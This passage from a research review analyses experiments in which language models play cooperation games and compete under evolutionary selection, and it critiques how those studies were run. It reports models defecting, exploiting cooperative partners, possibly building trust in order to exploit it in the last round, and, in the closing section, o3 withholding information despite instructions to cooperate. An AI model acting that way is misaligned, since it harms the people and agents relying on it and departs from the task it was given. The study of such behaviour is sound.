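With two selfish players, the two collective players keep contributing, and the selfish ones also contribute from the third round until the second-to-last. With three selfish players, the only contributor stops after one round, and nobody contributes again.

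Across the full sets of strategies, Gemini's groups coped best as the share of selfish strategies grew, particularly in the Public Goods Game. Willis and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first round, in which Gemini's selfish strategies are far more likely to cooperate than the other models', although the most typical one doesn't. A group of selfish players never starts cooperating if each waits for the others to contribute first.

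The GPT strategies also suggest a reason besides the lower return why large groups are more fragile. Suppose that 40% of a large population uses the collective strategy and the rest use the selfish one. If groups form at random, about 52% of groups of 4 will have enough collective players to sustain cooperation, but only about 7% of groups of 64 will, because the mix of strategies in a large group is nearly always close to that of the population.

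An individual's choice is also less likely to matter in a large group. If the population is evenly split between collective and selfish players, a player in a group of 4 has a 37.5% chance of being decisive, meaning that exactly one of the other three is collective and one more is enough to sustain cooperation. In a group of 64, the chance of being decisive is about 10%. Being decisive is worth about 16 points over 20 rounds in either case. On average, the collective strategy would therefore earn about 5.4 points more than the selfish one in groups of 4, but about 0.25 points less in groups of 64.

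This example has only two strategies and a sharp threshold, so it exaggerates how abrupt the change would be among hundreds of strategies. It also leaves out competition from the other models, which GPT's collective strategies did poorly against even in groups of 4.

### When users copy one another

In the third analysis, each of the 512 users has a model and an attitude and draws a strategy from the matching set. Users play in groups of 4 or 64, compare payoffs, and may copy another user's combination of model and attitude. If a user earns π and the other user earns π′, the probability of copying is:

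p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco adapted from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The selection strength β determines how much payoffs matter. If β is 0, users copy with probability one half whatever the payoffs. If β is very large, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

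| Other user earns | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point less | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 points more | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 1 point more | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Willis and colleagues set β to 1 in their main simulations. The effect of this value depends on how they scale payoffs. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) explains that multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. A lead of 1 point per round gives a copying probability of 0.73. If users compared their totals over 20 rounds, the same lead would be 20 points and copying would be practically certain.

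The results suggest that payoffs were compared on a scale closer to points per round than to 20-round totals. In the Public Goods Game with groups of 4 and β at 0.25, each of the six combinations of model and attitude ended up with 12% to 18% of users. An even split would be 17%, so selection was weak. Comparing totals would probably have produced clearer winners.

The table below gives the average final share of users with each combination, with β at 1 and 16 games per user in each generation. Willis and colleagues found minimal differences between these results and their main ones, which used four games.

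| Model and attitude | Public Goods, 4 | Collective Risk, 4 | Common Pool, 4 | Public Goods, 64 | Collective Risk, 64 | Common Pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 12% | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 26% | 37% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 36% |
| Gemini, collective | 19% | 4% | 42% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini, selfish | 26% | 11% | 42% | 17% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT, collective | 8% | 7% | 6% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
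| GPT, selfish | 8% | 33% | 2% | 66% | 79% | 31% |
| **Welfare efficiency** | 63% | 57% | 90% | 4% | 23% | 14% |

In groups of 4, no combination of model and attitude won a majority in any game. Selfish Claude and selfish Gemini tied in the Public Goods Game, selfish Claude was slightly ahead of selfish GPT in Collective Risk, and Gemini's two attitudes shared the lead in the Common Pool Resource game. In groups of 64, selfish GPT clearly won the first two games, while selfish Claude had a small lead in the third.

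Cooperation can survive even when most users have selfish assistants. In the Common Pool Resource game with groups of 4 and β at 4, selfish Gemini reached 87% of users, and only 12% still had a collective assistant. Welfare efficiency was nonetheless 94%, higher than under weaker selection. Gemini's selfish strategies do well together in this setting.

The strength of selection, β, can also change which assistant wins. In Collective Risk with groups of 4, selfish Claude led selfish GPT by 33% to 22% when β was 0.25, but selfish GPT led by 59% to 12% when β was 4. In the Common Pool Resource game with groups of 64, Claude led by 26% to 21% at the lower β, and GPT led by 61% to 29% at the higher β. Nobody knows which β would describe real users, who may also be loyal to a brand or find it hard to switch. The simulations are therefore a poor basis for predicting which assistant would spread.

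The effect of group size is much more consistent. At all three selection strengths, welfare efficiency was at least 49% in every game with groups of 4 and at most 26% in every game with groups of 64. This also held when each user played more games, which makes collective users less likely to meet mainly one another by luck.

### A large population is different from a large group

Cooperation does not necessarily get harder as the number of users grows. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the same copying rule with β at 1, but kept the group size at six and varied the population size. Five models played a Collective Risk game against one another, choosing their contributions round by round.

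When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to the others in its group. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk of disaster was moderate or high. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred as soon as the population had seven or eight members.

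Everyone in a group faces the same disaster, so the lowest contributor always does at least as well as the others in that group. If users can only compare themselves with others in their own group, they will copy the lowest contributor, even when its behaviour made the group miss the target. In a larger population, they can also see that members of successful groups earn more.

This probably isn't the main reason Willis and colleagues' large groups collapsed. Their 512 users form eight groups of 64 for each game, so any two users have only about a 12% chance of being in the same group. Most comparisons are therefore between users in different groups, as in Huynh and colleagues' larger population. The low return on contributions and the small chance of being decisive are more plausible causes.

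### Do newer models do worse?

In the abstract of February 2026, Willis and colleagues wrote that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes for society than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The abstract of the current version doesn't repeat this claim. The experiment had changed in several ways:

| | February 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
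| Attitudes | Exploitative or collective | Selfish or collective, with four words for each |
| What players see | Everyone's moves and payoffs | The number of cooperators |
| How users copy | The top 64 keep their choice, and the rest copy others in proportion to payoff | The Fermi rule |
| Leader in Public Goods, groups of 64 | Exploitative Claude, in all 100 runs | Selfish GPT, with 66% of users |

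The current version no longer includes the older models, so it can't test the February claim that newer ones do worse.

Even the February comparison couldn't show that release date was the cause, because the models also differed in size, developer and whether they reasoned at length before answering. The claim also applies only to agents with selfish instructions. A model that exploits others more effectively when asked to may simply be better at following instructions. In February, Claude's exploitative strategies won most of the contests, but Claude was also the only model whose collective strategies achieved the best possible outcome in the Common Pool Resource game at every group size. A more capable model could therefore make outcomes better or worse, depending on what its users ask for.

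Other studies don't support a simple trend either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, but in *CoopEval* recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that cooperation rose from one generation to the next at some developers and fell at others. Cooperation can also vary greatly with model size. In the same comparison, Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, while its four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the group games may therefore be a poor guide to how larger Claude models would behave.

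Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both versions of the group experiment. In the Public Goods Game with groups of 64, its selfish strategies won every run of the earlier version but had 6% of users in the later one. Because the model was the same in both, the difference must come from its competitors, the prompts, what players could see, how users copied, or chance in the strategies it wrote.

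Large groups, however, reduced welfare in both versions. In the February version, moving from groups of 4 to groups of 64 reduced welfare efficiency from 20% to 12% in the Public Goods Game, from 52% to 20% in Collective Risk and from 73% to 5% in the Common Pool Resource game. Because the two versions used different models, prompts and copying rules, together they are much better evidence of this effect than either is alone.

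## Games played move by move in evolving populations

In the group games, models wrote their strategies in advance. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead have models choose every move, then calculate which models would spread, and *CoopEval* does the same. Selection wiped out a cooperative model in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments but pushed cooperation close to the maximum in *CoopEval*. Most of this difference comes from the rules of the games rather than the models.

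### Language models among classic strategies

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Six of them had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Besides Tit-for-Tat, the classic strategies included:

- **Grim Trigger**, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the match.
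- **Suspicious Tit-for-Tat**, which opens by defecting and then copies the other player's last move.
- **Bayesian**, which estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best response.
- **Random**, which cooperates half the time.

Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and four used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh had 20 players, four each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. All these models are now well out of date.

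A tournament had five phases, and in each phase every player met every other player once. Between phases, the number of copies N of each strategy or model changed according to its average score per move, F:

N′ = N × (F / F̄)²

F̄ is the average of these scores, counting each type of player once. Squaring the ratio strengthens selection. The simulation then rounds N′ to a whole number and restores the population to its original size by removing copies of the lowest scorer or adding copies of the highest scorer.

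Rounding has a large effect in such small populations. A type with two copies gains one only if it scores at least 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores over 13% below. In one tournament with the newer models, no type gained or lost a copy in any phase. Every score may simply have stayed between these two thresholds, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call the result an "equilibrium sweet spot". A larger population might have shown a slow drift.

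### Why shorter matches favour defection

After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament. The expected number of rounds is 1 divided by that probability, ignoring the 30-round limit, which has only a slight effect.

Suppose the other player uses Grim Trigger. Always cooperating earns 3 points per round. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each round that follows, so cooperation pays only if the match is expected to last more than two rounds:

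| Chance of ending after each round | Expected rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

A higher chance of the game ending weakens the case for cooperating because the other player has fewer later rounds in which to retaliate. It doesn't change the immediate gain from defecting.

Defection becomes the better choice once the game is likely enough to end, and the threshold depends on the opponent. Against Grim Trigger, it is a 50% chance of ending. Tit-for-Tat is more forgiving, so alternating between defection and cooperation beats constant cooperation once the chance exceeds one third. Against Random, defection is always better because a player's moves don't affect Random's later ones.

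### Which models survived

The table shows how often the OpenAI and Google models cooperated, and how many copies each had in the last phase. Each started with two copies, except in the three-model tournament, where each started with four.

| Tournament | OpenAI cooperation | Google cooperation | OpenAI copies | Google copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 81% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Older models, 25% | 80% | 47% | 2 | 2 |
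| Newer models, 10% | 88% | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| Newer models, 25% | 87% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 96% | 2% | 0 | 16 |
| Newer models, 10%, with a Random player added each phase | 87% | 84% | 2 | 3 |
| Three models, 10% | 96% | 93% | 3 | 6 |

Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the last tournament, cooperated 96% of the time and went from four copies to five.

The 75% tournament is the only one in which a language model died out. Three quarters of its matches end after a single round, and most of the classic strategies open by cooperating, so Gemini could earn 5 points against most of its opponents by defecting from the start. It grew from 2 copies to 4, 8 and then 17. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. From the fourth phase on, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat were left. These two defect against each other, so nearly every player was earning about 1 point per round.

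In this tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17. Payne and Alloui-Cros find it intriguing that the scores were so close, but GPT-4o mini's average covers only the early phases, while Gemini's also includes the late ones, when no exploitable opponents were left.

The population rule probably sped up the extinction. Rounding alone would eliminate a type with two copies only if it scored less than half the average, which seems unlikely for GPT-4o mini. More likely, Gemini's growth made the population too large, and the simulation removed the lowest scorers to compensate. Without this rule, GPT-4o mini might have lasted another phase or two, but it would still have been declining.

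In the other tournaments, the final numbers of copies are weak evidence of which model did better. With the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two, although their average scores were 2.80 and 2.79.

### How many tournaments support each comparison

The OpenAI model cooperated more than the Google model in all seven tournaments, but this result comes from only two pairs of models, so it doesn't show much about the companies behind them.

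Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, so the evidence that cooperative models die out in very short matches comes from one tournament, as does all the evidence about Claude. They compared older and newer models using two pairs of tournaments, and tested the effect of repeatedly adding a Random player using one pair.

The cooperation rates are more reliable than the survival results because each 24-player phase had 276 matches. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 96% and 2%, but repeating the experiment could easily have given a different number of survivors. The results don't carry over to other designs. In the Moran simulations, aggressive strategies took over populations of Gemini 2.5 Flash strategies as rarely as they took over populations of GPT-5.4 Mini strategies.

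### Reactions to exploitation

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often a model cooperated immediately after a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected. In the standard 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini did so 16% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3%. When a Random player joined in every phase, the rates rose to 23% and 11%. In the three-model tournament, Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving at 63%, followed by GPT-4o mini at 47% and Gemini at 9%.

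Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such rates as part of each model's strategic "fingerprint". However, GPT-4o mini's rate tripled between two tournaments that had the same chance of ending and differed mainly in its opponents. The measure is based only on the previous round, so it counts a reliable partner's first defection the same as a hostile player's tenth. The rate therefore depends on the opponents as well as the model.

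Comparing models within one tournament is fairer, since they faced similar opponents. In the three-model tournament, Claude forgave more than GPT-4o mini and ended with more copies, which doesn't suggest that forgiveness is a handicap. But GPT-4o mini fell from five copies to three in a single phase. For rounding alone to cause this, its score would have had to be at least 16% below the average, which is hard to reconcile with how much all three models cooperated. The fall may be another result of the rule for restoring the population size.

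GPT-4o mini cooperated conditionally in the 75% tournament, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play as "pure, unconditional cooperation". Their figures show that it retaliated five times after a defection, and the published 17% rate of cooperation after a defection implies that it had only six chances to retaliate. Its weakness in such short matches was that it opened by cooperating, and most matches ended before it could react.

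### What the written explanations show

Over the seven tournaments, the models wrote 31,949 short explanations of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a random 10% of them by whether they mentioned how long the match might last and whether they considered the kind of opponent being faced. The two classifiers agreed in 84% of cases on match length and 87% on the opponent.

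Gemini mentioned the length of the match more often than the OpenAI models did. The paper's summary gives 95% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI, but its figures for individual tournaments combine to 70% and 58%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The explanations from the 75% tournament fit the models' behaviour. Gemini mentioned the match length in 146 of the 148 explanations that had an agreed classification, and cooperated in only one of those 146 cases. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 3 of 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of the match ending but still cooperated because doing so "could foster trust".

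Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that models use this written reasoning to reach their decisions, not just to justify them. Their best evidence is Gemini's one exception, when it cooperated after calculating that the match would last four rounds on average instead of the correct 1.33. With four expected rounds, cooperation would have made sense against many opponents, so the choice follows from the mistake. This is suggestive, but it's a single case.

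Their other evidence is weaker. Outside the 75% tournament, both models cooperated less when they discussed the opponent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a sign that the discussion affects the decision. But the models have no history to discuss on the first move, when they probably cooperated most of the time. This alone could produce the correlation. The lack of history could also explain why 70% of Gemini's explanations in the 75% tournament didn't discuss the opponent, since about three quarters of all moves in matches this short are first moves.

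A better test would alter the reasoning and see whether the move changes. For example, an experimenter could insert a wrong match length into a half-finished explanation and let the model complete it.

### Four games and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* asks which rules could make selfish players cooperate. It uses four games:

- In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, mutual cooperation earns 2 points each and mutual defection 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator gets nothing.
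- In the **Public Goods Game**, there are three players and the pot grows by half, so a contributor gets back only half of each unit it gives.
- In the **Traveler's Dilemma**, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2. Undercutting by one step always pays when the other player names a higher number than 2, so careful reasoning leads both down to 2.
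- In the **Trust Game**, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The mechanisms change the rules without forcing anyone to cooperate. With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see their new partner's record. A second version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how their partners had behaved.

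The other two mechanisms work in a single round. A mediator is a program that players can let move for them. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same number of points if the other player acts independently.

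A contract adds payments between the players. Suppose each player must pay the other 2 points if the other cooperates. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3 but pays 2, which leaves 1, while the cooperator ends with 2. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each model proposes a mediator or contract, and the players vote on the proposals. A contract takes effect only if everybody signs it.

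### Results with and without the mechanisms

*CoopEval* tested six models in every possible match-up and repeated each one three times. For the reputation mechanisms, the partners varied instead. *CoopEval* prompted every model to maximise its own points.

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about 20% of the time in the Public Goods Game and about half the time in the other games.

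The table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0% is what players get if everybody defects and 100% is what they get if everybody cooperates:

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record only | Reputation, longer record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 15% | 87% | 106% |
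| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 9% | 85% | 114% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 28% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 32% | 58% | 78% |
| **Average** | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

These payoffs don't directly measure how cooperative a model is. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scores lowest because it cooperates with players who defect. Under contracts, a model can score above 100% by receiving payments from the others.

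Claude has a low average score under contracts, where *CoopEval* describes it as sometimes "overly nice". The average is low because of the Public Goods Game, where Claude scored about −31%. It scored between 81% and 89% in the other three games. The standard error in the Public Goods Game was larger than the whole difference between universal defection and universal cooperation, so three repeats can't establish Claude's typical result.

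### Cooperation among changing partners

Players recovered 59% of the possible gain from cooperation when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When partners changed every round, they recovered 32% or 23% under two reputation systems that showed them different amounts of history. The drop occurred in all four games. Moving from repetition to the simpler reputation system lowered the average from 89% to 67% in the Trust Game and from 36% to 4% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

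In theory, all the mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, although for reputation, the proof of the strongest version of this result requires the longer record. But the theory also allows everyone to keep defecting. Contracts may have worked better because a good contract makes cooperation the best choice regardless of what others do. Repetition makes it the best choice only if the partner will reciprocate, and reputation only if future partners, who may be strangers, will.

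When the models could see a partner's reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Because they punished defection without rewarding cooperation, a good reputation brought little benefit.

The longer record lowered payoffs, even though it should have helped the models distinguish justified from unjustified defection. In the Donor Game, by contrast, cutting the trace from three steps to one weakened the growth of cooperation among Claude's agents. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of these opposing results, though *CoopEval* suggests that models may struggle with long histories.

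In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler reputation system, longer matches led to lower average payoffs. Payoffs were 54% of the possible gain when the chance of ending was 30%, 41% when it was 20%, and 32% when it was 10%. Theory predicts the opposite, since a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

With repetition, the corresponding figures were 86%, 77% and 84%, which show no clear trend. This is less surprising, because with CoopEval's payoffs, cooperating with Grim Trigger earns more than defecting whenever the chance of the game ending is below 50%, as it was in all three settings. In the tournament where GPT-4o mini died out, the chance was above 50%.

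### How selection makes the mechanisms more effective

*CoopEval* simulates selection as users gradually switching to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current population, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. This is a form of replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a type's share grows if it earns more than the average.

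Small differences matter over this many steps. If one model stayed 0.05 points ahead of another throughout, the ratio of their shares would grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The calculation reuses the payoffs from the original match-ups and changes only how often each match-up occurs.

| Rules | Average payoff, equal shares | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
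| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The mechanisms become more effective because selection removes models that use them badly. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. As their shares fall, the remaining models meet better partners and cooperation rises, although no model has changed its behaviour.

This effect is especially strong in the Public Goods Game, where one uncooperative partner can spoil cooperation for the other two. Suppose only three of the six models cooperate reliably with one another. If all six had equal shares of the population, one group in eight would consist entirely of these three models, but once selection had removed the others, every group would. In the actual results for repetition, the average payoff rose from 33% to 99% of the possible gain.

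*CoopEval* has no such result for reputation, because partners kept changing and there was no fixed set of match-up payoffs to calculate selection from. The finding that selection favours cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation, which was the least effective mechanism and the one closest to the Donor Game.

### When a cooperative model loses

The extinction of GPT-4o mini is consistent with the results of *CoopEval*. When the game had a 75% chance of ending, defection earned more even against Grim Trigger, so selection favoured the defectors. Selection also favoured defectors in *CoopEval* when there was no mechanism, pushing out GPT-4o and lowering the average payoff. When the rules made cooperation profitable, selection instead removed models that failed to cooperate. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer tournaments, which also repeat the game, the more cooperative models always survived.

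GPT-4o did badly in CoopEval under both kinds of rules. It cooperated when doing so lowered its payoff and often failed to cooperate when doing so would have raised it. In some cases it recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation without a mechanism may therefore reflect poor play rather than a cooperative disposition, and the payoffs alone can't distinguish the two.

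The advantage of exploiting others can also be temporary. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen3-30B initially earned 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when everybody contributes, so some of its earnings must have come at the expense of other players. After selection changed the population, it earned only 1.47 and was one of the weakest models. Gemini also ran out of players to exploit in the 75% tournament, but by then no cooperators were left to replace it.

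CoopEval's selection started with equal shares of six models and no strategies designed to exploit others. Most of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments included such strategies. Adding a few of them to CoopEval's population after selection had settled would show whether the surviving models could keep cooperating when a new kind of defector arrives.

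## Comparisons from batteries of games and survival simulations

Some widely quoted comparisons of language models omit part of the evolutionary cycle. Either every match starts afresh, or agents can die but no new agent inherits anything from the survivors. These studies can measure how cooperative a model is before selection and how much its behaviour depends on its partners, but not how its cooperation responds to selection.

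### Cooperation rates for 25 models

The broadest comparison is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The games include auctions, bargaining and tests of trust, but the cooperation rates come from only ten of them: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games, and three games about shared bills, shared resources and crowding. Most matches lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and all earlier moves, and labelled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

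GPT-5 Nano cooperated least, at 1.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most, at 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models differed much less in games of coordination and strategic reasoning.

A higher cooperation rate doesn't always earn a pair of players more points. In the harshest of the four Prisoner's Dilemmas, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore each average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 if they always cooperate.

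The models also faced different partners. Affonso had 16 mostly cheaper models play one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, with five trials for each combination. The other nine models, including the four Claude models at the top of the ranking, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The table shows how often six models cooperated after each kind of move by the partner, and how often the partner's previous move was cooperative:

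| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

If Haiku had met as many cooperative moves as Opus did and had responded to them at its own rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first, instead of 37%. This would remove a little under half of the gap between the two models. The correction is rough because a cooperative model gets more cooperation from Tit-for-Tat, so its partners' behaviour is partly a result of its own.

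Affonso concludes that the developer is the strongest predictor of cooperation. The published rates support this for Anthropic but hardly for the other developers. By sums of squares, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variation among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only about 2% when Anthropic's models are excluded.

Extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation rates. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate went from 39.8% without it to 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

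### Change from one generation to the next

In Affonso's summary, cooperation at OpenAI fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four model generations, while at Google it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI series starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano, which is a smaller size, and it counts GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano as separate steps. It's more informative to compare models of the same size:

| Model line | Cooperation, oldest to newest |
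|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

The trends are clear among the small models, but the larger ones don't follow them. GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case, so these reversals are probably not just noise.

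The paper also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That can't be right, because GPT-4o Mini defected about 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 94%, which is less than double. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Even so, cooperation can change enough from one version to the next that a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. For example, we can't infer much about GPT-5.4 from GPT-4o's poor performance in the Donor Game.

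### What the last round says about motive

A player who knows that round 10 is the last can defect then without fear of retaliation. Against Tit-for-Tat, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, and cooperating nine times before defecting earns 32. If both players expect defection in round 10, their choices in round 9 can't affect what happens next either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection from the start, but people still cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds.

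| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini 3 Pro builds trust to exploit it at the end. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models might instead not apply backward induction to these games.

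Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the final round may have an even simpler explanation. The model played something close to Tit-for-Tat throughout, and a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in round 10 if its partner cooperated in round 9, even without any special commitment to cooperation.

The instructions probably matter too. The sample prompt lists the payoffs but doesn't include an instruction to maximise points. The *CoopEval* prompt did include one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then defected almost every time in one-shot dilemmas, where retaliation is also impossible. If Sonnet 4.5 values cooperation for its own sake, a simple instruction can apparently override that value.

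Researchers could partly separate these explanations by first asking the model which move earns more in the last round. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, it hasn't overlooked the incentive, but it might be following a habit or have assumed that points weren't its only goal.

Under selection, a player who defects only in the final round, round 10, should spread through a population of Tit-for-Tat players, because it earns 2 extra points per match. Players who defect from round 9 could then do even better, and cooperation might break down round by round from the end. Games against fixed partners can't test this, because those partners never change their strategies.

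A high cooperation rate also doesn't reliably predict how a model's strategies compete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 70.9% of the time in Affonso's games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's basic Moran simulations, the two models' aggressive strategies took over the population equally rarely.

### When helping costs nothing

A model can fail to cooperate because it isn't disposed to help or because it can't organise the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) presents an experiment designed to distinguish these causes. Agents lose nothing by helping, so the experiment isn't a social dilemma.

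Ten agents, all running on the same model, share 100 pieces of information and always have two tasks each. Each task requires four particular pieces, and an agent can look up who holds them and request them. The holder can send a copy at no cost and keep the original. The prompt tells all agents to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole group, but each agent's own earnings depend only on the tasks it submits.

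A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task once it is complete finishes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared them with this program. They then automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- If the software makes all the requests, an agent only has to send what others ask for. A low score then points to unwillingness.
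- If the software answers all the requests, an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. A low score then points to inability.

The scores below are percentages of the program's output. The last column shows truthful answers as a percentage of requests when nothing was automated. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes send information without a request.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated | Requests answered |
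|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The separation shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 did badly in the ordinary game for different reasons. Gemini sent information readily but was bad at requesting it and finishing tasks, while o3 could do the work but often didn't send what others needed.

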